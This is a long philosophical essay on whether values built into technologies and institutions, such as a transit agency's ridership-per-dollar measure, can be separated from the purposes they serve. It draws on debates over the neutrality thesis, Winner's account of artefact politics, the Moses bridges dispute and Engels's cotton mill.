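# Can the values built into technologies and institutions be separated from the values they are meant to serve?

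## The question and the terms it needs

People build technologies and institutions to serve purposes. Many philosophers and social theorists argue that these bring values of their own, especially efficiency, which can displace the original purposes. Others reply that technologies and institutions are only means, and that the people who use them decide what they are for. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of technology and value theory, and in large part also to sociology and economics.

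A city runs a bus network so that people can get to jobs, clinics and parents who need looking after. The agency that draws up the timetable works to a different measure, the number of passengers it carries per dollar spent. The two aims often agree, since a full bus is taking many people where they want to go, but they conflict at the edges of town. Human Transit's *Basics*, an introduction to transit planning by the consultant Jarrett Walker, describes an imaginary town whose planner has a fixed number of buses. To get the most riders, the planner puts every bus on the few busy streets, which keeps waits short but leaves some districts without service. For the same operating cost, the planner could instead spread the buses over all the streets so that everyone lives near a stop. Each route would then run so seldom that few people would be willing to wait.

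Walker holds that the choice between high ridership and wide coverage has no technical answer. In Human Transit's *Abundant Access* (2013), he assigns such choices to elected boards because the answer depends on what a community wants its transit to do. High ridership also serves other purposes, including less driving and a lower subsidy per rider, while wide coverage helps people who cannot drive. Planetizen's *Where Ridership-Only Service Design Comes Up Short* (2023) reports Walker's argument that access to opportunity is a better guide to service design than ridership alone.

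If the city agrees with him, could it stop using passengers per dollar to run the network and still keep the access to work and care? Access is the network's served value, the value that people set up a system or keep it going to serve. Passengers per dollar expresses a built-in value, one that a system tends to promote because of how people made or organised it, whatever its present users want. Here, that value is a form of efficiency, the ratio of a chosen output to the resources spent on it.

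### Values, ends and means

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller defines a value broadly as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, whether by how much people care about them or by how things ought to be. Miller is answering Joseph Pitt, who defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and holds that it motivates action. Miller objects that Pitt's definition comes close to ruling out, by wording alone, that an object could hold a value. He adds that a person can value the beauty of mathematics without any urge to do mathematics. A pragmatist might answer that something with no effect on conduct isn't a value. Miller's definition is the better starting point because it leaves more questions open. A goal is narrower than a value, since it is a particular state of affairs that someone sets out to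 bring about.

Something has final value for people if they value it for its own sake, and instrumental value if they value it for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) draws out the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. If we keep asking why each thing is good, we eventually reach something that just is good, whose value does not derive from anything else. Money is the standard example of something with only instrumental value. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), money buys a house near a good school, and the schooling in turn may be good only for what it leads to.

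The bus timetable is near the start of a similar chain. The bus gets a patient to the clinic, the clinic treats her, and the treatment restores her health, where many people would stop asking why. Philosophers distinguish what causes a good from what amounts to it, and call the second sort of value constitutive. A regular bus from the patient's street makes up much of her access to the clinic, rather than causing it in the way that treatment causes recovery. *Value Theory* treats the difference as unimportant for many purposes and counts both sorts as instrumental. The difference matters somewhat for the bus network, because a means that is part of an end is harder to describe separately from that end.

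### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Philosophers have often used "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that this runs two distinctions together. The first, between ends and means, concerns whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The second concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets it from another source. "Instrumental" should therefore be contrasted with "final", and "intrinsic" with "extrinsic".

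Whether someone values a thing for its own sake or as a means is a separate question from whether its worth lies in itself or in its effects. Rae Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) describes a miser, who values money for its own sake although its worth lies in its effects, and a schemer, who treats a person as a mere means although she has worth in herself. Adding a friend, who values a person for her own sake, and a shopper, who values money for what it buys, covers all four combinations.

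| | Someone values it for its own sake | Someone values it for the sake of something else |
|---|---|---|
| It has its value in itself | A person, to her friend | A person, to the schemer |
| It has its value from another source | Money, to the miser | Money, to the shopper |

The miser is making a mistake, but Korsgaard thought that people can value an extrinsically good thing as an end without making one. Her model was Kant's account of happiness, which everyone wants for its own sake but which is good only in the presence of a good will. She also gave the example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Shelly Kagan's example was the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, stated the shared claim in general form, that some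 final values are not intrinsic. Defenders of the older view can reply that if the pen matters only because of its link with Lincoln, then the link is what is good for its own sake, and the pen is good only because the link requires it. That argument remains controversial.

A planner may at first want riders because riders are people getting to work, and later want ridership for its own sake. Ridership has then become one of her ends, but given Korsgaard's distinctions, it does not follow that it has become good in itself, or even that it is good at all. Anyone who equates intrinsic goodness with being somebody's end must conclude that ridership has become good in itself, and must call good whatever people happen to pursue.

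Critics have amended the scheme. In a discussion at Dissoi Blogoi's *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), Michael Pakaluk suspected a deeper problem because Korsgaard describes one contrast in terms of how people value things and the other in terms of what has value. Langton applies both contrasts to how people value things and to the value things have. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew of it, so instrumental value cannot be only a matter of how people regard a thing. And a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage values it neither as an end nor for its effects. Korsgaard herself allowed that people value luxurious instruments for their own sakes on condition that they are useful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one thing may have both final and instrumental value. A transit manager may therefore value an efficient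 timetable both for its own sake and for what it does for passengers.

### What "intrinsic" means when people say it of a technology

Someone who calls efficiency an "intrinsic value" of a technology usually means a built-in value. In the strict philosophical sense, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, such as being round, and not on its relations to other things, such as being dear to somebody. Many philosophers also use "intrinsic" for what Korsgaard calls final value, out of respect for tradition. People use the word loosely outside discussions of technology too. Karen Green's *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* (1996) applied Korsgaard's contrast to the common environmentalist claim that there are intrinsic values in nature.

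A built-in value is rarely intrinsic in the strict sense. The timetable's bias towards busy streets depends on where people live and how far they can walk. In a town with evenly scattered homes, the same scheduling rule would have no busy streets to favour. Miller gives the example of a gun floating in outer space, with nobody to use it and no standard for judging its use. He also reports Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes's view that any values in artefacts would have to be extrinsic, meaning relative to human standards, and final, meaning more than a means to other values. Whether artefacts hold such values is disputed, and the term "built-in value" does not settle the dispute. The term also does not imply approval, since a system can promote something that nobody would want on reflection.

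### Technologies and social structures

A technology, as the term is used here, is an artefact with a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes technical artefacts as objects that people make to serve a purpose, which excludes waste and by-products. Many philosophers hold that a full description of such an object has to mention both its physical make-up and somebody's intentions. A knife has to be able to cut, whatever its maker intended, and calling a ticket machine broken means comparing what it does with what somebody meant it to do. Some definitions are much broader. Pitt has defined technology as "humanity at work", which makes technical action hard to tell from any other kind. Miller keeps to material objects and explicitly excludes a state bureaucracy or a city.

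A social structure is a standing arrangement of rules, roles and rewards within which people act, such as a bureaucracy, a market or a system of targets. In the bus network, the vehicles, shelters and ticket machines are technologies. The agency with its departments, the labour market from which it hires drivers, and the ridership target are social structures. A conclusion about technologies does not automatically hold for social structures, because a low bridge keeps out tall vehicles whatever anyone believes about it, while a target has an effect only through people who act on it. "System" covers both where the difference does not matter.

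### Three senses of "separate"

The built-in value and the served value are separable in thought if a person can state each without referring to the other. For example, a doctor can explain what it means for a patient to reach the clinic without mentioning passengers per dollar, and an accountant can calculate passengers per dollar without asking where anyone was going.

The two values are separable in design if someone could remake the system to serve the same purpose without the built-in value. The agency could, for instance, stop ranking routes by the riders they attract and redraw them so that every district has a usable bus to the clinic. Engineers commonly describe design as translating a client's needs into functional requirements, and those requirements into exact specifications. On that description, access to work and care is the need, passengers per dollar is a requirement somebody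 chose to express it, and the question is whether a different requirement could express that need.

The values built into a system can be separated in practice from the values it is meant to serve if the people who use or run it are guided by the latter. For example, planners who must report passengers per dollar every month may still check who can get to the clinic, and change the routes when access is poor.

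Two values can be separable in one sense but not in another. Suppose that the national government pays the city by the passenger, and that the city has no other money for buses. Anyone can still describe access and ridership separately, but the city cannot afford a network that ignores ridership, so the two values are separable in thought but not in design. Planners may still separate them in practice by letting access guide their decisions and giving the clinic route whatever service they can spare. Now suppose that the money comes without conditions and the city already has a workable plan for wider routes. The values are then separable in design. But if the planners have spent their careers earning promotion by ridership, they may never look at the plan, and the values will not be separated in practice.

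A built-in value that cannot be defined without the value it serves may still be separable from it in practice. Suppose an agency schedules its buses to provide the most clinic visits per dollar. Nobody can state that aim without mentioning clinic visits, which are part of what the network is for. But the agency could stop maximizing the ratio and still provide the visits at a higher cost.

### The claims in dispute

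One claim is that artefacts and institutions carry values. This contradicts the neutrality thesis, the view that only the uses of a technology have moral value. The claim bears most directly on separation in design, because if the preference for busy streets is built into the routes and depots, changing the agency's values will not remove it.

Another claim is that optimisation puts efficiency at the centre. To optimise is to choose, from the options the constraints allow, the one that scores highest on a stated objective. A planner might, for example, seek the most passengers on a fixed budget. Critics of optimisation argue that this sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out, and that people who work by a score come to care about the score. Their criticism therefore applies to practice as well as design.

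The remaining claim is that values and goals depend partly on the resources available. A resident who has never had an evening bus may not think of evening visits as something she wants, and a city with few buses may come to expect little of them. The city might then define adequate access as whatever its budget can supply. If it did, its officials could no longer state the served value without mentioning cost, and the two values would no longer be separable even in thought.

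## Whether an artefact can contain a value

Noam Chomsky reportedly called technology "basically neutral" and compared it to a hammer, which people can use to build a house or crush someone's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes a similar point about GPS, which its inventors meant for launching nuclear missiles and which now helps deliver pizzas. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) cites both as evidence that the neutrality thesis has support well beyond philosophy, although philosophers of technology widely reject it. The dispute bears mostly on separation in design, because if an artefact contains a value, a city may have to rebuild the artefact to remove that value.

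### Pitt's argument

Joseph Pitt gives the most explicit defence of the thesis in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). Miller reconstructs his argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An artefact embodies a value, in any sense that is not trivial, only if people can identify the value empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
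3. Therefore artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt does not argue directly that an embodied value would have to be identifiable. Miller suggests that the requirement comes from Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes some difference to people's lives. The requirement also fits Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement that moves people to act, since a value could hardly move someone who could not recognise it.

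Pitt argues that nobody can find a value in an artefact, and he asks what colour values are and how much they weigh. He imagines an engineer who says that a car's design incorporates his value of efficiency. We can look at the drawing, but the drawing is not the car. In the car itself we find a fender whose curve depends on its material, but no further item that is the efficiency. Pitt makes the same argument against a well-known and disputed claim that low bridges on Long Island embody racism. The blueprint of such a bridge has many numbers on it, and he sees no principled way to call the clearance a value and the depth of the roadbed a mere measurement.

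Pitt also asks whose value an artefact would embody. Virginia Tech's football stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players, while others see it as a symbol of all that is good about the university. He argues that these values belong to people, and that seeing a building as a symbol of one's values does not put them into the building.

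The words "only in a trivial sense" refer to Pitt's fallback position, which he develops more fully than the rest. He argues that every human decision involves values, and that a finished product results from a great many decisions by designers, managers and marketers. If values did pass into the product, there would be too many to tell apart, and saying that the product embodies values would be true but uninteresting.

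### The knife and the sea dike

In *Can technology embody values?*, another chapter of the same volume, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) try to refute the neutrality thesis with counterexamples. They first narrow it to the claim that artefacts never have values that are both final and extrinsic. They exclude instrumental value because defenders of neutrality already accept that a gun is useful for various ends. They also exclude value that an object would have apart from all human standards, because an artefact has its function only in relation to people. For an artefact to embody a final and extrinsic value, that value would have to depend on the artefact's physical properties. As Miller explains, a rare stamp may be valuable, but it does not embody that value because its rarity is not a physical property.

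*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) quotes the two conditions that Kroes and van de Poel set for an artefact to embody a value. Its designers must have designed it for that value, and the properties they gave it must be able to achieve or contribute to the value in suitable circumstances. A boulder that happens to keep out the sea does not embody safety, because nobody designed it, and neither does a dike too weak ever to hold back the water. Kroes and van de Poel also distinguish the value an artefact embodies from the value its designers intend and the value people realise in using it. On this view, a sound dike embodies safety even if the town leaves its floodgates open and the streets flood.

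An ordinary knife does not meet the conditions. Its function is to cut, and although cutting bread may serve health or survival, we can say what a knife is for without mentioning either. The function of a sea dike is protection from flooding, which Kroes and van de Poel think we can hardly distinguish from the value of safety. If they are right, a dike's function cannot be separated in thought from the value it serves, as a knife's can.

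The contrast depends partly on wording. We could describe a dike's function as "holding back water up to a certain height", which is as neutral as "cutting", and we could describe a scalpel as a tool for restoring health. A defender of the contrast can answer that engineers cannot settle the height of a dike without deciding how much risk of flooding people should bear. Tollon similarly says that safety is part of the dike's design specification. This shows that the value influenced the design, but it leaves open whether the value is now in the dike itself or only in the specification and the people who wrote it.

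### Miller's replies

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He argues against the requirement that values be identifiable, because a value can be present even if no one can detect it. City benches with high bars between the seats keep homeless people from sleeping on them, and most passers-by may never notice this. He thinks values in technology are so effective because people hardly recognise them.

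Heyndels replies that this does not refute the requirement. Someone who cannot program could not tell from Twitter's code whether the company boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer could, which is enough to make the fact identifiable. The reply is correct, so the argument depends on whether anyone at all can identify a value in an artefact.

Miller argues that people can build values into artefacts, starting from a definition of a value as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A bench could hardly hold a value on Pitt's definition, because a bench endorses nothing, but a ranking is easier to build into a bench. Whoever chose the bars ranked several people sitting above one person lying down, and the bars enforce that ranking on everyone who comes by.

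Miller answers the question about colour and weight by saying that scientific observation is not simply looking either. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's claim to have discovered the electron would have been little more than a report of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. People who look for values in artefacts also have to reason about what they see, using theories about what matters. They can ask what would justify a feature, or they can read the design documents. The documents for one game environment that teaches girls to program list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Miller treats the documents as evidence that the values are in the artefact, not as the place where the values are.

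He compares the stadium with a five-dollar bill, which is money only because people collectively believe it is, but remains money even if one person disagrees. The physical object also limits what people can take it to represent. A dingy set of a dozen bleachers could hardly stand for a university's prestige.

In another of these replies, Miller says that a danger sign embodies safety partly through its material, since a sign must be readable to protect anyone. Heyndels points out that a defender of neutrality can agree that people need suitable materials to express a value and still hold that the materials themselves are neutral.

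Miller's most precise proposal is a test he calls the Values-Principle. Under this test, we may say that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features.

The value comes from the function. Keeping people from sleeping in public is a value-laden function in a way that bearing weight is not. The condition that the function needs particular features then ties the value to the object. A firing squad can use any thick wall, so the wall does not embody killing. The condition about other justifications excludes features that an innocent purpose explains. A kitchen knife needs a sharp edge to be an effective weapon, but it also needs one to cut bread. Miller means these conditions to be sufficient together, not necessary, so an artefact that fails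 one of them may still embody a value.

### Divided benches and death-camp furnaces

The divided bench easily meets the conditions about function and features. Keeping people from sleeping there favours some members of the public over others, and doing so requires bars or something similar. It is less clear that the bars have no other justification. A council could say that they help frail people to stand up and leave some space between strangers. If that justification is reasonable, the Values-Principle does not show that the bench embodies hostility to homeless people, even if the council installed the bars out of hostility and thought of frail people only afterwards. Heyndels's example of a bench with spikes is clearer, because spikes do not help anyone to sit.

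Eric Katz's analysis of the Nazi death camps, which Miller adopts, concerns artefacts for which there is no such excuse. The furnaces the camps used to burn the bodies of murdered people, most of them Jews, differed physically from ordinary cremation furnaces. They had more chambers, to speed up the process, and no ornament. They also mixed the ashes of different people, since there would be no mourners to bury them. The builders gave up none of the speed that an ordinary crematorium gives up for the sake of the dead and their families.

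These features served to destroy bodies quickly after mass murder. A city could also want a fast furnace after an earthquake, but Miller, following Langdon Winner, distinguishes a type of technology from a particular specimen of it. Fast furnaces in general may have other justifications, but engineers built these for the victims of the camps, and nothing else justified them.

That answer relies on what the furnaces were for. Katz's details show that an evil purpose shaped the artefacts down to their internal layout, which refutes the common idea that the camps were ordinary equipment used by evil people. But a defender of neutrality can accept this and still say that the evil lies in the purpose. Miller sees that the defender might also place it in the camps' staff and procedures, and he explicitly makes the stronger claim that the bricks and iron parts themselves can embody values. The Values-Principle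 alone does not establish that claim, because its first condition already includes a function, and the defender will say that the function is somebody's purpose.

### Values that outlast their makers

Pitt's fallback is that even if some artefacts embody values, this is trivial. Miller illustrates the point with a choice between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a much cheaper one. Engineers have to decide how certain they must be that the cheaper method is safe, and the more they care about cost, the less certainty they will demand. The ceiling reflects how they weighed cost against certainty about safety. Pitt would add that any other human decision reflects its maker's values just as much.

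Miller answers that material things last. A later generation may reject the builders' values and still have to live with what they built. New York could have designed its subway from the start for people with disabilities. To make it fully accessible now, the city would have to dig up much of it and move water, electricity and communications lines, which Miller considers practically impossible. Old software is also hard to replace, because the people who wrote it have often left and much of what they learned survives only in the code. An organisation that starts again has to recover that knowledge.

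Social practices can also be hard to change, as Miller grants, and some artefacts are easy to change. A council can unscrew the bars from a bench in an afternoon. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to answer the charge of triviality. A decision to cancel an evening bus reflects somebody's values, but a new manager can reverse it within weeks. A station without lifts may exclude people for a century.

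The argument from durability does not show that artefacts embody values. The subway's builders may never have thought about passengers in wheelchairs. If so, the effect of their neglect is what has lasted, and it would have lasted just as long if the neutrality thesis were true.

### Functions and possibilities for action

Heyndels thinks Pitt fails to find values in artefacts because he describes artefacts as mere physical objects and leaves out their functions, without which nobody could call a hammer broken. Heyndels sorts functions by whether anybody intended them, and by whether they help to explain why the artefact exists or only what it contributes to some larger system.

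| | Somebody intended it | Nobody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| It helps to explain why the artefact exists | A sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of itself as a group |
| It contributes to a larger system | A dike works with ditches and pumping stations to control floods | A camera that fails to track black people's faces adds to racial inequality |

Researchers already identify the functions of artefacts empirically. Historians test claims about what a planner intended against documents and rival explanations, and anthropologists find that ritual objects serve social functions the community itself does not recognise. Heyndels argues that if people can identify functions, they can identify the values that go with them. An artefact embodies a value when its original purpose was morally good or bad and most of its later uses deserve the same judgement.

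The reference to later uses allows an artefact's value to change. On most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to be used to kill people, but others have used it that way. Kroes and van de Poel tie the value to the designers alone. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that this fixes the value permanently when the artefact is made.

The camera in the table is a real case from 2009, when a video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but not a black man's. Nobody is known to have wanted this, so it falls outside Kroes and van de Poel's account. The Values-Principle does not cover it either, although Miller thinks the failure may reveal the makers' tacit judgements about whose needs mattered. Heyndels says the camera goes against the value of fairness because it contributes to inequality, and that its makers may be to blame for not checking.

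A problem with this extension is that, as Heyndels admits, almost everything contributes to some larger system, and even a water bottle plays a marginal part in the global economy. We have to look for harm to pick out the contributions that matter morally, and a defender of neutrality will say that we then need to talk only about the harm.

Klenk's own account leaves out designers' intentions. He starts from James Gibson's concept of an affordance, which comes from ecological psychology. An affordance is a possibility for action that an object offers to a person or animal with certain abilities. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. In Tollon's summary, artefacts embody values by enabling valuable actions. A chair in an empty room still affords sitting, so an affordance does not depend on use, and Klenk concludes that the affordance's value does not depend on use either.

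Tollon, like Klenk, is dissatisfied with explaining an artefact's values by its designers' intentions. Nobody can observe them directly, and the finished object is compatible with many different intentions. If intentions determine an artefact's values, those values also seem to be in the designers' heads and not in the artefact.

Affordances raise a problem because nearly any heavy object affords killing. Tollon responds by grading affordances on how strongly the object invites the action (their force) and how much the action matters to the person concerned. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but he thinks the AK-47 does so more forcefully, partly because of its range and partly because its makers explicitly designed it to be as lethal as possible. The second reason relies on the makers' intentions, which the account was supposed to do without.

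The accounts disagree about two imaginary benches. One council puts bars on a bench to stop homeless people from sleeping there. Another puts identical bars on an identical bench, in a similar street with similar passers-by, so that hospital patients can push themselves up. On the affordance account, the benches embody the same values because both give frail people something to hold and stop tired people from lying down. On Heyndels's account, the benches embody different values because only the first has the intended function of keeping people away. Heyndels could still criticise the hospital bench, but would need evidence that it contributes to a wider pattern of inequality.

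The affordance account is the better guide for deciding which bench to rebuild, since a person looking for a place to sleep faces the same bars in both streets. Heyndels's account better fits the different judgements most people would make of the two councils, but we can judge a council by its aims without supposing that the bench contains them.

### Restating the claim as aims and likely uses

A defender of neutrality can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the value is in the object. On this view, "The bench embodies hostility to homeless people" means only that the council wanted to keep homeless people from sleeping there and that the bars get in the way of anyone who tries to lie down. Pitt says something close to this when he allows that a planner might put up certain structures out of prejudice, but denies that the structures have the planner's values.

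Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn defend a moderate position of this kind, which Tollon describes. In one example, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, they die; otherwise, nobody is hurt. The bomb affects how we evaluate the terrorist's action. A defender of neutrality can accept this without claiming that the bomb itself has moral value.

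Miller argues that the restatement weakens the case against building terrible things. If death camps were neutral, he says, they would need to have good uses as well as bad ones, and engineers would have to weigh the good against the bad before refusing to build them. We reject slavery outright, whatever it might do for economic growth, and we can reject the camps in the same way if they are evil in themselves.

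This does not follow. The neutrality thesis concerns where moral value lies, and it allows that all the likely uses of an artefact may be bad. Someone who believes that mass murder is wrong whatever its benefits can also believe that it is always wrong to help with it knowingly. An engineer who holds both beliefs will refuse to build the camp. She does not need to weigh benefits against harms, or to think that the buildings themselves are bad. Slavery is also a practice, so a defender of neutrality can readily condemn it.

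Each side also accuses the other of giving people an excuse for what they do. Pitt says that people who blame machines are avoiding responsibility for their own choices. If a car's brakes fail and a child is hurt, the fault lies with whoever neglected the brakes or made them badly. Miller replies that arms companies use neutrality to avoid responsibility when they say that they merely supply tools. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who wrote in his memoirs that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". Neither charge settles whether an artefact can contain a value, because people can abuse a true thesis as readily as a false one. Speer's remark is a reason to teach engineers that their work has moral consequences, but a defender of neutrality can accept that too.

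The restatement does have a difficulty, because the neutrality thesis confines moral value to an artefact's uses, and artefacts also affect people who are not using them. The divided bench keeps a homeless man on the pavement at three in the morning, when nobody is using it. Miller's example is a wall around a luxury housing complex, which makes the neighbours walk around it although they are not its users. A defender of the thesis cannot always appeal to designers' aims instead, because the camera's makers may have had no relevant aim, and the aims behind an old structure may be forgotten. To cover these cases, the defender has to refer to an artefact's likely effects on everyone, users or not, given its physical make-up and surroundings.

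Once the defender does that, the restatement differs little from the affordance account. Both sides can agree on what the council wanted, how its wishes explain the bars, and what the bars do to people. They still disagree about whether a tendency to promote what somebody values is itself a value. Klenk thinks it can be, and compares it to a disposition such as curiosity, which seems valuable in itself as well as useful. A defender of neutrality can answer that we prize curiosity as part of a person's character, and that a rifle's power to kill is bad only because of the killing.

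That disagreement does not affect whether artefacts have built-in values, because a built-in value is only a tendency to promote something. A defender of neutrality who accepts that artefacts have likely effects accepts such tendencies. A new council that wants people to be able to sleep on the bench will have to remove the bars, whether or not the bars ever contained the old council's hostility.

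## Technologies that require a particular social order

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He argued that the design of a technology can settle a dispute in a community, as the bars on a divided bench settle who may use it. A council can remove those bars and keep the bench. Winner also examined a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, or strongly favour one, however engineers design them. If this is true of a technology, engineers cannot separate its purpose from its form of authority, and people who object to the authority have to give up the technology.

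### Designs that settle a dispute

Winner's best-known example is the bridges over the parkways on Long Island. Robert Moses, who directed public building in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, had about two hundred low overpasses built there, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, held that Moses chose the height to keep buses off his parkways, out of class bias and racial prejudice. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, the public park Moses was famous for, while poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, found it harder to reach. Miller adds that an open political restriction would probably have met opposition, which the low bridges avoided.

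Another of Winner's cases goes against the assumption that employers adopt machines for efficiency. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than those made by the old process. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time they had helped him destroy the union his skilled moulders had organised.

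A technology can have such an effect without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose in a single pass, and breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000. Winner reports that the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two critics who studied the case concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a long-standing pattern of agricultural research at public universities favouring large businesses.

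The job losses follow fairly directly from what the machine does. The fall in the number of growers is harder to attribute to it, because Winner does not compare tomatoes with crops that farmers kept picking by hand, and small farms may also have been closing for other reasons.

### The dispute over the bridges

The evidence about Moses's motive is thin. Bernward Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) traces it to two interviews in Caro's book, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Only Shapiro was in a position to know what Moses had asked for, and Moses had reportedly told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Koppelman, interviewed almost half a century after the events, had measured one bridge with a yardstick, found eleven feet of clearance at the curb, and concluded that Moses meant to exclude buses.

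Joerges also gives an innocent explanation for the low bridges. Parkways throughout the United States barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, and he found only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, and higher bridges would have cost considerably more. Visitors also didn't have to use the parkways, since Long Island had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads. Joerges says that Moses never pursued explicitly racist schemes, but does not present him as free of prejudice.

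The ban on buses weakens Caro's account without refuting it. A later government can repeal a ban, so a planner who wanted to keep buses out permanently would still have had a reason to build low. Some later measurements also favour Caro. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared the clearances of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the time, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. A ban that applied to all parkways does not explain that difference. But Moses may have been saving money, or fitting each bridge to its surroundings, which Joerges says he took great care to do. If the bridges on the other parkways were already too low for buses, building even lower would not have kept out any more buses.

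Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, called the story an urban legend that can never be settled. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that urban legends have no known author, whereas anyone can trace this story to its source. He added that his own argument had not depended on Moses's intentions. Woolgar and Cooper are probably right that nobody will establish those intentions, but Campanella's figures make one rival explanation less likely, so research can improve on the legend. Joerges expected scholars to cite the story less, but Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) still use it, alongside an analysis of social media algorithms.

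Even if Moses never meant to exclude anyone, the bridges still stop buses. In 2018 a bus full of students hit a low overpass on the Southern State Parkway, and dozens were injured. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) describes the parkways as physically enforcing a legal restriction on commercial vehicles. The bridges therefore have a built-in value, since they favour travel by car whatever Moses wanted.

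The claim about who reached the beach is more doubtful. People had other routes there, and Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses said that the 80-cent fare drove low-income families to Coney Island instead. The height of the bridges cannot by itself explain why Jones Beach remained largely white.

Joerges concludes more broadly that the power people find in buildings comes from recognised rights to control and use them, and only rarely from their shape. This goes too far, because if New York repealed its ban, every bus operator would have the right to use the parkways, but the buses would still not fit under the bridges. The harvester and McCormick's machines also support Winner's claim about design, whatever Moses wanted.

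### Engels's cotton mill

In all these cases, people could have built something similar with different effects. For example, a higher bridge carries a road just as well. The stronger claim is that some technologies allow no such choice because they require a particular social order. Winner takes his main statement of this claim from Friedrich Engels's essay "On Authority" (1872), which attacked anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether.

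Engels asks his readers to imagine that a revolution has removed the capitalists and the workers now own the cotton mill together. The cotton still has to go through several operations in different rooms before it becomes thread. Some workers run the steam engine and others carry the product from room to room, so each depends on the others being at work. The steam engine fixes the timing. The workers therefore still have to obey regular hours and put the needs of the factory before their personal wishes, or production stops. Engels called the machinery of a big factory "much more despotic than the small capitalists", and he made similar arguments about railways and ships at sea.

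Engels's argument works against anyone who thinks people should never have to follow a common rule, but it does not show that a mill needs bosses. The engine makes common hours necessary but does not determine who chooses them. A worker who starts at six because her colleagues voted for six is under discipline without being under a manager. Engels treats coordination and authority as the same thing. Marx expected something different from the same machinery. Winner reads him as arguing in *Capital* that mechanisation makes the old division of labour technically obsolete, and that capitalism then reproduces it in the factory.

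Winner says that "requires" here means practical necessity, as a car requires wheels, and not logical necessity. So even if Engels is right that a mill cannot be designed to run without discipline, its purpose can still be understood separately from that discipline, since anyone can explain what thread is without mentioning obedience.

### What "requires" can mean

Many writers who say that a technology brings a social order with it do not say how tightly the two are connected. Winner separates technologies that require certain social conditions from those that are strongly compatible with them but do not strictly need them. He also distinguishes conditions inside the technical system, among the people who run it, from conditions outside it, in the rest of society. Combining these two distinctions gives four different claims.

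| | Conditions inside the system | Conditions outside the system |
|---|---|---|
| The technology requires them | An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command | A country that relies on nuclear power may need a totalitarian state to do so safely |
| The technology is strongly compatible with them | Large industrial systems suit management from the top | Solar power suits local democracy |

The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular social order. He argues that because the bomb is so lethal, those who hold it need a centralised chain of command, closed to any influence that could make it unpredictable, whether the state is a democracy or a dictatorship. But the requirement covers only the people who control the weapon, and Winner says democratic states must try to keep the habits of secrecy and command from spreading into public life.

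Advocates of solar power make the weaker claim that it would help communities govern themselves, though it does not require democracy. They say it is more reasonable to build solar equipment in many small installations than in large central plants, and that local people can understand and control small installations. Winner doubts that the equipment alone will have this effect, and says the result will depend on the particular hardware and on the institutions people build around it. A company can cover a desert with panels and sell the electricity to distant cities, and its customers then have no more control over the panels than they would over a coal plant.

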